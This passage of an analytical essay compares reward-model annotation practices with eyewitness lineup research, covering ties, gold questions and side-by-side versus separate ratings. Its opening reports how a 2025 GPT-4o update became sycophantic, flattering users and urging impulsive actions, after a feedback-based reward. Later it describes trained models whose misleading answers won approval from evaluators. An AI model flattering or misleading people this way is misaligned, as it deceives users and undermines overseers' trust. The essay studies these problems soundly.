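The problem became public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

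The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so we can't say how much of the shift came from the feedback reward.

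Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial with users was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had used in training. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial too. OpenAI needed a test that didn't depend on users' approval, such as questions where the user is known to be wrong, to find out whether learning to please people had made the model less honest. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and will delay a release over concerns about behaviour even when users like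 the model.

ChatGPT's users also judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect this makes sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They propose that reward models trained on such judgments will be more sycophantic than those trained on judgments by people who didn't write the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested this, though a company could do so by having both groups judge the same answers.

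### Checking claims before style

If tone distracts annotators from errors, a form could ask them to check an answer's claims before they rate it as a whole. Hosking and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this might help. One group of crowdworkers checked answers for a list of errors before giving an overall score, and another group gave only the score. The first group's scores were more closely related to the errors it had reported. Some of this relationship would exist anyway, because a person who dislikes an answer may both report more errors and give it a low score. The comparison also doesn't show whether the scores became more accurate.

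A stricter version would separate the claims from the style. A person or a model would list the factual claims in plain sentences, and an annotator would check them without seeing the original answer. Another annotator would rate the writing. This seems to be untested on answers that differ in tone, and it would miss errors in how an answer connects its claims. Several of the misleading arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment had such errors.

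### Sources, time and expertise

Giving annotators the source is sensible but not sufficient. Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage and a bonus for accuracy, and still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers. They probably had too little time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and reading one in three minutes would require about five times the normal reading speed. The people who originally determined the right answers had no time limit, so the questions were answerable. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time, so we don't know how many of the mistaken approvals a longer limit would prevent.

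Expertise is also hard to separate from effort. The researchers in Hosking and colleagues' study found far more errors than the crowdworkers, but they also worked more carefully. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, although programming experience evidently didn't protect the students. In OpenAI's case, the experts noticed a problem that hadn't shown up in users' votes, but they couldn't say exactly what it was. An expert's vague objection is a good reason to look for the fault before releasing a model, though not to reject the model outright.

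### Warnings and critiques

A company might also warn annotators that models can sound sure when they are wrong. The experiments with jurors suggest that a general warning will do little, or will make annotators doubt good and bad answers alike. Jurors already knew that a disguise makes identification harder, but they needed someone to connect this to the case in front of them.

A critique does this for a model's answer. For example, an annotator could check a critique's claim that the quotation in the second paragraph leaves out a sentence that reverses its meaning. Because a critique can also be wrong, the result with opposing experts may be a useful guide. A second critique could defend the answer, and the annotator would judge between the two. Wen and colleagues list critiques and debates among the methods others have developed to help evaluators, but note that most studies haven't tested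 them on subtle, misleading errors. They didn't test either method on their own trained models. The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiments described earlier are a reason for caution, because seeing an AI's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate when the verdict was wrong.

### Correcting the reward

Developers can also correct the scores instead of the labels. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 cancels the annotators' preference and keeps agreement at 20% however hard the developers train. Shapira and colleagues have not tried this in training, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the highest-scoring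 of several answers. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model under strong training may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

Whichever remedy a company chooses, it can repeat Wen and colleagues' measurement after each round of training. It would have the old and new models answer questions with known answers, then check how often annotators approve each model's wrong answers. Gold questions built from an older model's mistakes are unsuitable for this test, because annotators may still catch those mistakes easily. If annotators approve a larger share of the new model's wrong answers than of the old model's, the company should not treat a rise in overall approval as progress.

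## Should options be shown together or one at a time?

An answer's confident tone may matter more when an annotator can see a cautious answer beside it. A company could avoid the contrast by having annotators rate one answer at a time. Psychologists have argued since 1985 about whether to show the faces in a lineup together or one at a time. For years most of them thought witnesses did better seeing the faces one at a time, but many now think witnesses do better seeing them together, largely because they measure performance differently.

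### Choosing the closest match

A witness makes a relative judgment by picking whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit. To make an absolute judgment, the witness compares each face with their memory and picks someone only if the match is good enough. Relative judgment is dangerous when the culprit is absent, because someone in the lineup will still look most like him.

Gary Wells tested how far witnesses rely on relative judgment in an experiment he published in 1993. He staged a crime for 200 people and warned them all that the culprit might not be in the lineup, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*. Half of them saw a lineup of the culprit and five fillers. The other half saw the same lineup without the culprit's photograph, which Wells had removed and not replaced. Wells and colleagues give the results:

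| Witness's choice | Culprit in the lineup | Culprit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit | 54% | – |
| Filler who looked most like him | 13% | 38% |
| One of the other four fillers | 12% | 30% |
| Nobody | 21% | 32% |

If the 54% who picked the culprit had all recognised him and would have accepted no one else, removing him should have raised the share who picked nobody from 21% to 75%. It rose only to 32%, so about four in five of the people who would have picked the culprit seem to have picked somebody else when he wasn't there.

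### One face at a time

In 1985 Rod Lindsay and Wells introduced the sequential lineup to discourage relative judgment. The witness sees one photograph at a time and says yes or no to each, and the procedure stops at the first yes. Witnesses can still compare a face with earlier ones, but they can't know whether the next will be a better match, so they have to rely more on memory. The usual procedure, in which the witness sees all the photographs together, became known as the simultaneous lineup.

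In Lindsay and Wells's experiment, 43% of witnesses picked the innocent suspect from a simultaneous lineup, compared with 17% from a sequential one. Correct identifications fell only from 58% to 50%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Other laboratories found similar results, and some police forces in the United States, Canada and Britain adopted sequential lineups.

As studies accumulated, they showed that sequential lineups also reduced correct identifications. In a 2011 meta-analysis by Steblay, Dysart and Wells, when the culprit was present, witnesses picked the culprit from an average of 52% of simultaneous lineups and 44% of sequential ones (the hit rate). When the culprit was absent, they picked the innocent suspect from 28% of simultaneous lineups and 15% of sequential ones (the false-alarm rate).

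Supporters still preferred sequential lineups because they had a higher diagnosticity ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The ratio was 0.44/0.15 = 2.93 for sequential lineups and 0.52/0.28 = 1.86 for simultaneous ones. If half of all suspects were guilty, 75% of the suspects picked from a sequential lineup would be guilty, compared with 65% of those picked from a simultaneous one.

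### Better discrimination or more reluctance

The diagnosticity ratio can rise even when witnesses are no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Wixted and Mickes (2014), in *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification*, show this with witnesses who all have equally good memories but differ in how strong a match they demand before they choose:

| Response criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio |
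|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 66% | 34% | 1.9 |
| Neutral | 47% | 14% | 3.4 |
| Strict | 25% | 2% | 12.5 |

As the criterion gets stricter, false alarms fall faster than hits, so the ratio of hits to false alarms goes up. A sequential lineup could therefore raise this ratio just by making witnesses more reluctant to choose.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates reluctance from discriminability. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for a range of criteria. The three rows above are three points on one curve. If a second procedure only changed the criterion, its points would fall on the same curve. If it helped witnesses discriminate, its curve would be higher, with more hits at any rate of false alarms. Doctors have compared diagnostic tests this way since the 1970s.

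Researchers can draw the curve for a lineup from witnesses' confidence ratings. They first count only the choices that witnesses were 100% sure of, then those at 90% or more, and so on down the scale. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, were the first to compare lineup procedures with these curves. In their three experiments, nearly 1,800 people watched a film of a man stealing a laptop and then saw either a simultaneous or a sequential lineup. The simultaneous curve was reliably higher in one experiment. In the other two, one of which used unfair lineups, the difference was too small to rule out chance. None of the three experiments favoured sequential lineups.

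Figures from the second experiment show how the ratio can favour the weaker procedure. Suppose witnesses at a simultaneous lineup choose someone even if barely confident, while those at a sequential lineup choose only if at least 60% sure.

| Lineup and choices counted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, any confidence | 53.0% | 9.8% | 5.4 |
| Sequential, at least 60% sure | 35.9% | 5.6% | 6.4 |
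| Simultaneous, at least 70% sure | 43.2% | 5.7% | 7.6 |

In the first two rows, the sequential lineup has fewer false alarms and a better ratio. But the police could get almost the same false-alarm rate from the simultaneous lineup by ignoring choices made with less than 70% confidence. In 1,000 lineups with a guilty suspect and 1,000 with an innocent one, they would then identify 73 more guilty people and one more innocent person than with the sequential lineup. Mickes and colleagues conclude that police never have a reason to use a procedure with a lower curve, because if they want fewer false alarms, they can use the better procedure with a stricter criterion.

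### Houston and the laboratory again

The Houston police study and the large laboratory study described earlier each used both kinds of lineup. Wixted and Mickes estimated d′ for both:

| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | 2.93 | 2.03 |
| Laboratory | 1.96 | 1.69 |

In the laboratory, where the truth was known, 64% of witnesses picked the culprit from a simultaneous lineup that contained him, compared with 56% from a sequential one. The estimated rate of picking an innocent suspect was about 7% for both. In Houston, the estimated criteria were also nearly the same for both, so the sequential lineup doesn't seem to have protected innocent suspects there either. When Houston witnesses were highly confident, 84% of their choices from simultaneous lineups were the suspect rather than a filler, compared with 73% from sequential lineups. That comparison is weak on its own because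 only 30 confident choices came from sequential lineups, but the difference in d′ was statistically significant.

Both studies used a version of the sequential lineup that is common in police work, in which witnesses see every photograph even after picking someone. This may be why the sequential lineups did not make witnesses more cautious, although the original version usually does.

### Why seeing faces together might help

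Wixted and Mickes's explanation is that witnesses who see all the faces together notice which features the faces share. Suppose a witness described a young man with dark curly hair, and the police chose fillers to match. Everyone in the lineup then has dark curly hair, so it can't help identify the culprit. A witness who sees all six faces can ignore the hair and concentrate on the eyes or the jaw. In a sequential lineup, the witness doesn't yet know that the others have the same hair, so the first man's may look like a striking match.

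Ignoring a shared feature helps because it removes noise. Suppose the distinctive features match the witness's memory better for guilty suspects than for innocent ones by 2 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A witness who judges by these features alone has a d′ of 2. Now suppose the shared feature, hair, matches equally well for both groups on average, also with a standard deviation of 1. If the witness adds the two impressions, the average gap between the groups is still 2, but the standard deviation rises to √(1 + 1) = 1.41, so d′ falls to 2/1.41 = 1.41.

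*Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* reports that simultaneous lineups also produce higher ROC curves than showing the witness only the suspect. This fits the explanation too, since showing only the suspect forces an absolute judgment and should work well if relative judgment is the main problem. The explanation also fits Mickes and colleagues' finding of little difference between the two kinds of lineup when the innocent suspect resembled the culprit more than the fillers did. In that case, comparing the faces draws attention to features that only the innocent suspect and the culprit share.

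### The remaining objections

Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, accept that simultaneous lineups often have higher ROC curves but doubt that witnesses discriminate better in them. They point out that the original sequential procedure stops at the first yes, which alone loses correct identifications because a witness who would recognise the culprit may say yes to a filler first.

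Suppose the culprit's photograph passes the witness's criterion 60% of the time and each filler's photograph passes 10% of the time. If the culprit comes first, the witness picks him 60% of the time. If he comes sixth, a witness with equally good memory picks him only 35% of the time (0.60 × 0.90⁵), because the witness must first reject five fillers.

Kaesler and colleagues built a separate mathematical model for sequential lineups to allow for this, and applied it to 22 earlier studies with 3,871 people. The average d′ was 0.91 for simultaneous lineups and 0.99 for sequential ones, a difference well within chance. The criterion was higher for sequential lineups (1.61) than for simultaneous ones (1.24). A new experiment and eight more recent studies also showed little or no difference in d′, although Kaesler and colleagues say there may be an effect too small for them to detect.

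Early stopping can't explain the results from Houston and the later laboratory study, because witnesses in both saw all the photographs. But Wixted and Mickes assumed that witnesses at both kinds of lineup base their decision on the best match among all six faces. If some people at sequential lineups stuck with an early choice after seeing a better match, their reluctance to switch would appear in the model as weaker memory.

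*Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* raises a different objection, that the usual ROC analysis groups witnesses who pick a filler with those who pick nobody. Neither kind of witness identifies the suspect, but one who picks a filler also shows the police that their memory is unreliable.

The evidence therefore supports using simultaneous lineups more strongly than it supports the theory that comparing faces improves discrimination. Studies that compare ROC curves find simultaneous lineups either better than sequential ones or about equal. If comparing faces does improve discrimination, the size of the benefit is unclear.

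### A test for any remedy

The dispute suggests that any procedure meant to reduce bias may help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or may only make them more or less willing to choose. A drop in one kind of mistake isn't enough to show which has happened, because the other kind may have increased.

Suppose annotators check answers for factual errors, and half of the answers contain one. A hit means reporting a real error, and a false alarm means reporting one that isn't there. The company tries two remedies. It warns one group that an answer may contain no errors, and it shows another group a relevant passage from the source beside each claim. If the annotators' impressions follow bell curves of equal width,

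d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of the curve. For the original form this gives 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37, allowing for rounding.

| Form | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio | d′ | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 1.37 | 75% |
| With the warning | 63% | 15% | 4.2 | 1.37 | 74% |
| With the source passage | 80% | 15% | 5.3 | 1.88 | 82.5% |

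Both remedies halve the false alarms, but the warning does so only by making annotators more cautious, whereas the source passage makes their judgments more informative. The warning may still be worthwhile, as it is for witnesses, if false alarms are the worse mistake. But a company could get the same effect by asking annotators how sure they are and ignoring the errors they report with the least confidence.

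The test needs some gold questions with correct answers and some with faulty ones. If all the answers are faulty, the company can't tell a perceptive annotator from one who reports errors everywhere.

### Two answers or one

A preference pair is like a simultaneous lineup of two, except that the annotator usually has to pick one. Annotators could instead rate each answer by itself, say from 1 to 7, and the company could compare the ratings.

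Asking people which of two answers is better avoids differences in how strictly they rate. If one person rates two answers 3 and 4 and another rates them 5 and 6, their ratings differ, but both prefer the second answer. AI models can also differ from people in strictness. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite a comparison in which a model rated 26% more search results "perfectly relevant" than human assessors had. They therefore checked whether models and people put results in the same order, without requiring their ratings to match.

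Differences in strictness between raters also add noise. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit, and a person's impression of any answer is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who compares the two will prefer A 76% of the time. If one person rates A and another rates B, and strictness also varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, A gets the higher rating only 69% of the time. Having the same person rate both answers removes this loss, as long as their standard doesn't drift and the scale is fine enough to record the difference.

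When a rater compares two answers, the rater's strictness applies to both and cancels out, much as a witness may learn to ignore hair that everyone in the lineup has. But comparison also draws attention to whatever differs. In a fair lineup, the police have made the photographs alike in most ways, so the remaining differences are mostly in the faces. Two answers from a model may differ in length, tone and formatting as well as accuracy, and those differences are easier to see. Comparing answers could therefore mislead a rater, even if comparing faces helps a witness.

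Ratings and choices can also disagree. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Bansal and others in which the preferences inferred from ratings were inconsistent with those inferred from rankings, for both people and AI models. Such a disagreement doesn't show which method is more accurate.

### Position and order

Annotators comparing two answers may favour one side of the screen, which may be why the second answer won more of the close comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Randomly swapping the sides removes most of the effect of this bias. Suppose 80% of annotators would choose answer A if position had no influence, and being second adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of being chosen. A then wins 87% of the time when it comes second and 71% when it comes first. With random order it wins 79% of the time, so the reward model learns a gap of about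 1.3 between the two answers' scores instead of 1.4.

Swapping also lets the company measure how much raters favor one position. If the sides are random and the second answer wins 56% of the time, the reason must be position or chance. Without random sides, the company couldn't tell whether the second answers won because of their position or because they were better.

Rating answers one at a time avoids side-by-side placement, but order can still affect the ratings. An annotator who has just read three terrible answers may be generous to a mediocre fourth. If the task is to find one acceptable answer in a list, the annotator may also stop early, which puts later answers at the same disadvantage as a culprit shown sixth in a sequential lineup. The company should give each annotator a different random order and, when it wants to compare answers, have the annotator rate all of them.

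### When the judge is an AI model

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether comparison makes irrelevant features more influential, using four open AI models as judges rather than people. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each judge first chose between two answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judge chose again. In a separate condition, the judge scored each answer alone from 1 to 7.

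| Feature added to the losing answer | Preference flipped, answers compared | Preference flipped, answers scored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordiness | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The original answers came from open-ended conversations, so some of the rewritten ones may really have been better. A second test avoided this problem by using answers that all followed the same formatting instructions, which a program could verify. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, and could declare a tie when comparing. They declared ties for 2–7% of the pairs, although every pair was tied. When they scored the answers separately, 85–93% of the pairs got equal scores.

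Few flips and many ties don't prove that separate scores are more accurate. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip and would call every pair a tie. Scoring answers one at a time might improve the judge's discrimination, or it might hide small differences, including real ones, as a strict criterion would. Tripathi and colleagues also compared answers that followed every instruction with assertive ones that broke one, two or three of them, which tests whether the judge notices real faults. They conclude that separate scores reflected quality better.

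These results come from AI judges and may not hold for people. An AI model can score an answer without having seen the other one, but a person who rates two answers in succession may remember the first. Tone may also sway people who rate answers separately, since crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study tended to give assertive answers higher overall scores.

### Comparing the two formats on annotators

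A company can test both formats on its own annotators. It would prepare some pairs in which one answer contains a known error and others in which both answers make the same claims but one sounds more confident. Half the annotators, chosen at random, would compare the answers in each pair, with ties allowed, and the other half would rate each answer separately. Ranking the faulty answer lower counts as a hit, and ranking either of two equally good answers lower counts as a false alarm.

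If comparing produced 80% hits and 30% false alarms, and separate ratings produced 63% and 15%, the two formats would have the same d′, like the first two forms in the earlier table. Separate ratings would seem less affected by tone only because annotators reported fewer differences of any kind. If separate ratings cut false alarms to 15% and kept hits at 80%, they would be better for that task. Asking annotators for their confidence too would let the company draw the whole ROC curve instead of a single point.

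Whether to show options together may depend on the task. If there is a clear standard, as when an annotator checks a claim against a source, a second answer adds little and may distract. But an annotator judging the quality of two translations could see a difference between them that they would miss reading each one alone. A company that uses pairs can make them more like a fair lineup by choosing answers of similar length and format, so that the differences annotators notice are more likely to be the ones it wants them to judge.

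## What if none of the options is right?

Even when two answers are alike in length and format, they may be equally good or both wrong. The police face this problem whenever the suspect is innocent, because then nobody in the lineup is the right choice. Telling witnesses that the culprit may be absent makes them more cautious, but many still pick someone.

### Lineups without the culprit

Testing a lineup procedure only with the culprit present can't show how dangerous the procedure is. A witness who picks the culprit may have recognised him or guessed, so pressing everyone to choose would seem to improve the results. When the culprit is absent, every choice is a mistake, so the same pressure produces more errors.

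In the large laboratory study described earlier, 1,383 people saw a simultaneous lineup without the culprit. According to Wixted and Mickes, 560 of them (40%) picked someone anyway. If the lineup had been fair and one of the six faces had belonged to an innocent suspect, about a sixth of those 560 people would have picked him. That is 93 people, or 7% of everyone who saw the lineup. The other 467 would have picked fillers.

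Most mistaken picks land on fillers, and the number of filler picks can be used to estimate how often witnesses guess. Bell and colleagues assume that if witnesses don't recognise the culprit and nobody stands out to them, they either guess among all the faces or pick nobody. In the laboratory study's 1,390 simultaneous lineups with the culprit, 895 people picked him, 211 picked a filler and 284 picked nobody. Since five in six guesses land on a filler, 211 filler picks imply about 211 × 6/5 = 253 guesses. The other 42 or so were lucky guesses among the 895 correct identifications.

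Of the 537 people in these figures who didn't recognise the culprit (253 + 284), 47% guessed. If people guessed at the same rate when he was absent, the 560 choices came from about 1,190 people who couldn't tell that he was missing, which would leave only about 14% of the 1,383 who could.

These calculations assume that all five fillers fit the witness's description. If only two do, a witness who guesses will pick the suspect one time in three, and innocent suspects would be picked in 13% of culprit-absent lineups instead of 7%. Bell and colleagues' model therefore separates guessing from choosing a suspect because he stands out. In their experiment, witnesses who chose this way were more often highly confident than those who guessed, so an unfair lineup won't reliably produce low confidence.

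### One person shown alone

In a showup, the police show the witness one person and ask whether he is the culprit. There are no fillers, so a witness who guesses yes always identifies the suspect, and the police can't tell that it was a guess. If witnesses said yes as often as people picked someone in the laboratory study, they would identify 40% of innocent suspects instead of 7%.

That is probably too pessimistic, because a witness who sees only one face has only one chance to find a match. Wixted and Mickes estimated that people in the laboratory study picked a face if its match was at least 1.41 standard deviations above the average for innocent faces. An innocent person shown alone would reach that threshold 8% of the time, hardly more often than witnesses would pick him from a lineup. The true risk depends on how many witnesses guess, or accept a weaker match, when the police show them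 only one person.

### Two bad answers

A witness at a showup can say no, but an annotator whose form has no tie option has to choose, even between two equally wrong answers to a medical question. The resulting label looks the same as it would if one answer were clearly better.

If annotators choose at random between two answers, a reward model will learn to score both answers equally. That is correct as a comparison, but two excellent answers would produce the same result as two dangerous ones. Annotators with no better basis for choosing may instead pick the longer answer, much as a witness with no memory of the culprit may pick the face that stands out.

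Arena gives visitors a "tie" button and a "both are bad" button. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors called 18.7% of the comparisons ties and said both answers were bad in another 17.0%. Without these buttons, Arena would have recorded those votes, more than a third of the total, as preferences. Other counts differ, probably because they cover different votes and define ties differently. *TODO* (2024) reports 29.4% ties in one set of Arena conversations, while *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models.

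A tie between two answers may reflect an easy question rather than equally good models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, probably because both models got them right. Models with similar ratings tied only slightly more often than others. The ratings predicted later votes slightly better when calculated without ties. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found more ties between closely matched models, so ties may carry some information about the models too. Ties are more directly useful for training a reward model, which scores individual answers.

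### A standard that rises

A company can learn something from a vote of "both are bad" that it can't learn from a preference, but the meaning of that vote can change. Chen and colleagues looked at fourteen pairs of unchanged models that visitors had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same visitors became harsher over time, and the rise remained after the researchers allowed for changes in the questions and the website. The likely reason is that people had become used to better models.

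Among visitors who picked an answer, the share who chose the stronger model's answer stayed flat in 2024. In lineup terms, people's response criterion for accepting an answer had risen, but they were no worse at telling which answer was better. A company can correct for such a shift by having annotators keep judging some old, unchanged answers. Chen and colleagues used other models' pairs to estimate each month's change and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19.

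### An easy way out

A company may worry that annotators will click "tie" to avoid a difficult comparison. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators could say that neither answer was valid, but only for very serious failures. They had to write a short explanation for any choice, so rejecting both answers saved little work.

Ties can hide real differences when the judge is an AI model. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers separately. In 3,662 pairs, both answers got the same score although one was better. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often people call a tie when they could have found a difference.

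"Cannot tell" should be a separate button from "tie", because it means the annotator lacks the knowledge to judge, not that the answers are equal. Annotators in the *VeriTrail* project reported doubt about many of the claims. A company can send items marked "cannot tell" to someone better qualified. If it records them as ties instead, it trains the reward model to give a right answer and a wrong one the same score.

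### Training on ties

Developers can drop tied pairs, treat each as half a vote for either answer, or extend the Bradley–Terry model. The usual extension dates from 1967 and adds a number θ, which is at least 1 and rises with people's readiness to call a tie:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + θ exp(−(rA − rB)))

P(B preferred) = 1/(1 + θ exp(rA − rB))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

When θ is 1, there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary one. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what gap in scores an ordinary reward model would learn if the form had no tie button and annotators flipped a coin whenever they would have called a tie. The last column of the table gives this gap for θ = 5.

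| Real gap | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | Gap learned from forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 2.15 |

The better answer still gets the higher score, but small differences shrink the most proportionally. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes forced choices are random and unaffected by length or tone. For generated video, *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the ordinary model often gives tied pairs clearly different scores, and uses the extended model to bring those scores closer.

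Simulations suggest that recording ties improves reward models. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a strong reward model in place of human annotators to label the same pairs of answers with and without a middle option, which counted as half a vote for each answer. With the middle option, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 77% to 80% for one model and from 82% to 86% for another. In a second experiment, they replaced some of the clear preferences with ties. Accuracy changed little even when 75% of the pairs were ties. When every pair was a tie, training failed, because a model can fit such data by giving every answer the same score.

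But simulated annotators don't click "tie" to save time, as people might. Liu, Ge and Zhu also trained models on ties, using labels from two AI models. Given the same instructions and the same roughly 160,000 pairs, one labeled 847 pairs as ties and the other 3,553. People may differ as much in what they call a tie, so a company would need to check whether different annotators' ties are equally useful.

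### Gold questions as fillers

A gold question is the closest equivalent in annotation to a lineup filler, because the company knows in advance which answer is wrong. But a witness who guesses may pick a filler, which exposes the guess in the decision that matters. A gold question only shows how the annotator handled a different item, so it is useful only if annotators treat it like the rest of their work.

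In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that gold questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. They propose using a reward model to find the pairs with the clearest winner, then having experts check them. In most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in the clearest tenth.

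They then tried such questions on 90 paid annotators and compared them with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". With both kinds of check, annotators who made a mistake did worse on the other items than those who made none, but the gap was larger for the realistic questions. An obvious check, like a lineup filler who looks nothing like the culprit, fools only people who are barely paying attention.

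If a company chooses gold questions with a reward model that tends to score longer answers higher, the longer answer will be correct in most of them. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will then pass. The company can prevent this by making sure the shorter answer is correct in half of the questions.

### Estimating attention from gold questions

A company can use gold questions to apply the model of careless annotators from *How Humans Help LLMs*. Let η be the probability that an annotator considers an item carefully instead of flipping a coin. If careful answers to gold questions are always right,

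gold accuracy = η + (1 − η)/2, so η = 2 × accuracy − 1

Someone who gets 45 of 50 gold questions right has an accuracy of 90% and an estimated η of 0.80. As with fillers, if 10% of the answers are wrong guesses, another 10% are probably lucky guesses. With only 50 questions, the margin of error on η is about 0.17.

If careful annotators get only 95% of the gold questions right, the same score implies a higher η, (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.89. The method fails when preferences are weak. Suppose a careful annotator and an expert each prefer answer A 60% of the time. They will agree 0.60² + 0.40² = 52% of the time, and someone flipping a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. In three of the four preference datasets that *How Humans Help LLMs* examines, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 items to tell careful annotators from careless ones reliably.

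A single score can also hide what kind of errors an annotator makes. An annotator who gets every question right when the better answer is longer, and 80% right when it is shorter, also scores 90% if there are equal numbers of each. That annotator may be attentive but biased towards longer answers, so the company should score the two groups of questions separately.

Companies can also base pay on gold questions, for instance by giving a bonus to everyone whose estimated η passes a threshold. Liu, Cai and colleagues note that annotators who know this may put in only enough effort to just pass, so luck decides more of the bonuses. In their mathematical model, the company does worse than if it could observe effort directly, and this loss shrinks slowly as it adds gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.4. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates that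 the same increase would cut it by a factor of about 4 if pay were proportional to the score. Neither result comes from an experiment with real pay.

### How many pairs have no real difference?

The model used to estimate how many Houston lineups contained the culprit relies on witnesses responding differently when he is absent. When Wixted and Mickes tested it on laboratory lineups, 35% of which contained the culprit, it gave estimates of 32% for simultaneous lineups and 37% for sequential ones. A company could try the same approach to estimate in how many of its preference pairs neither answer is better, but it would first need to know how annotators respond to such pairs.

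Food researchers test this by serving people two identical samples, which is the closest counterpart to a culprit-absent lineup. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) used this approach with more than 2,000 consumers. According to *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues), it is well established that many people report a preference between identical samples even when they can answer "no preference". *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) discusses using identical pairs to identify people who avoid that answer. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) combines identical and ordinary pairs to separate this bias from real preferences.

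Annotators would notice two identical answers, so a company might use answers that differ only in trivial wording. Suppose annotators click "tie" on 60% of these matched pairs, on 5% of gold questions with a clear winner and on 25% of ordinary pairs. If s is the share of ordinary pairs with no real difference,

0.60s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.25, so s = 0.36

This assumes that all the other ordinary pairs are as clear as the gold questions. If they include close calls, and annotators click "tie" on 15% of them, s falls to 0.22.

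Without a tie button, the company has to rely on disagreement between annotators, which is much less informative. The table compares two imaginary projects. In the first, 40% of pairs have no real difference, and annotators pick the better answer in 90% of the rest. In the second, every pair has a better answer, and annotators pick it 81% of the time.

| | 40% of pairs have no difference | Every pair has a difference |
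|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 69% | 69% |
| Three annotators all agree | 54% | 54% |
| Four annotators all agree | 44% | 43% |
| Four annotators split evenly | 18% | 14% |

Distinguishing these projects takes at least four labels per pair and several hundred pairs, but an even split may also mean that annotators hold strong and opposite views, as some did in the MultiPref data. Adding a tie button and some matched pairs would probably cost less than paying four people to judge every pair.

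## Is there a stable judgment to record?

A company could also look for pairs with no clear winner by giving the same annotator the same pair twice. An annotator with no real preference will often choose differently the second time. However, psychologists now advise the police not to repeat an identification test with the same witness.

### Why only the first lineup counts

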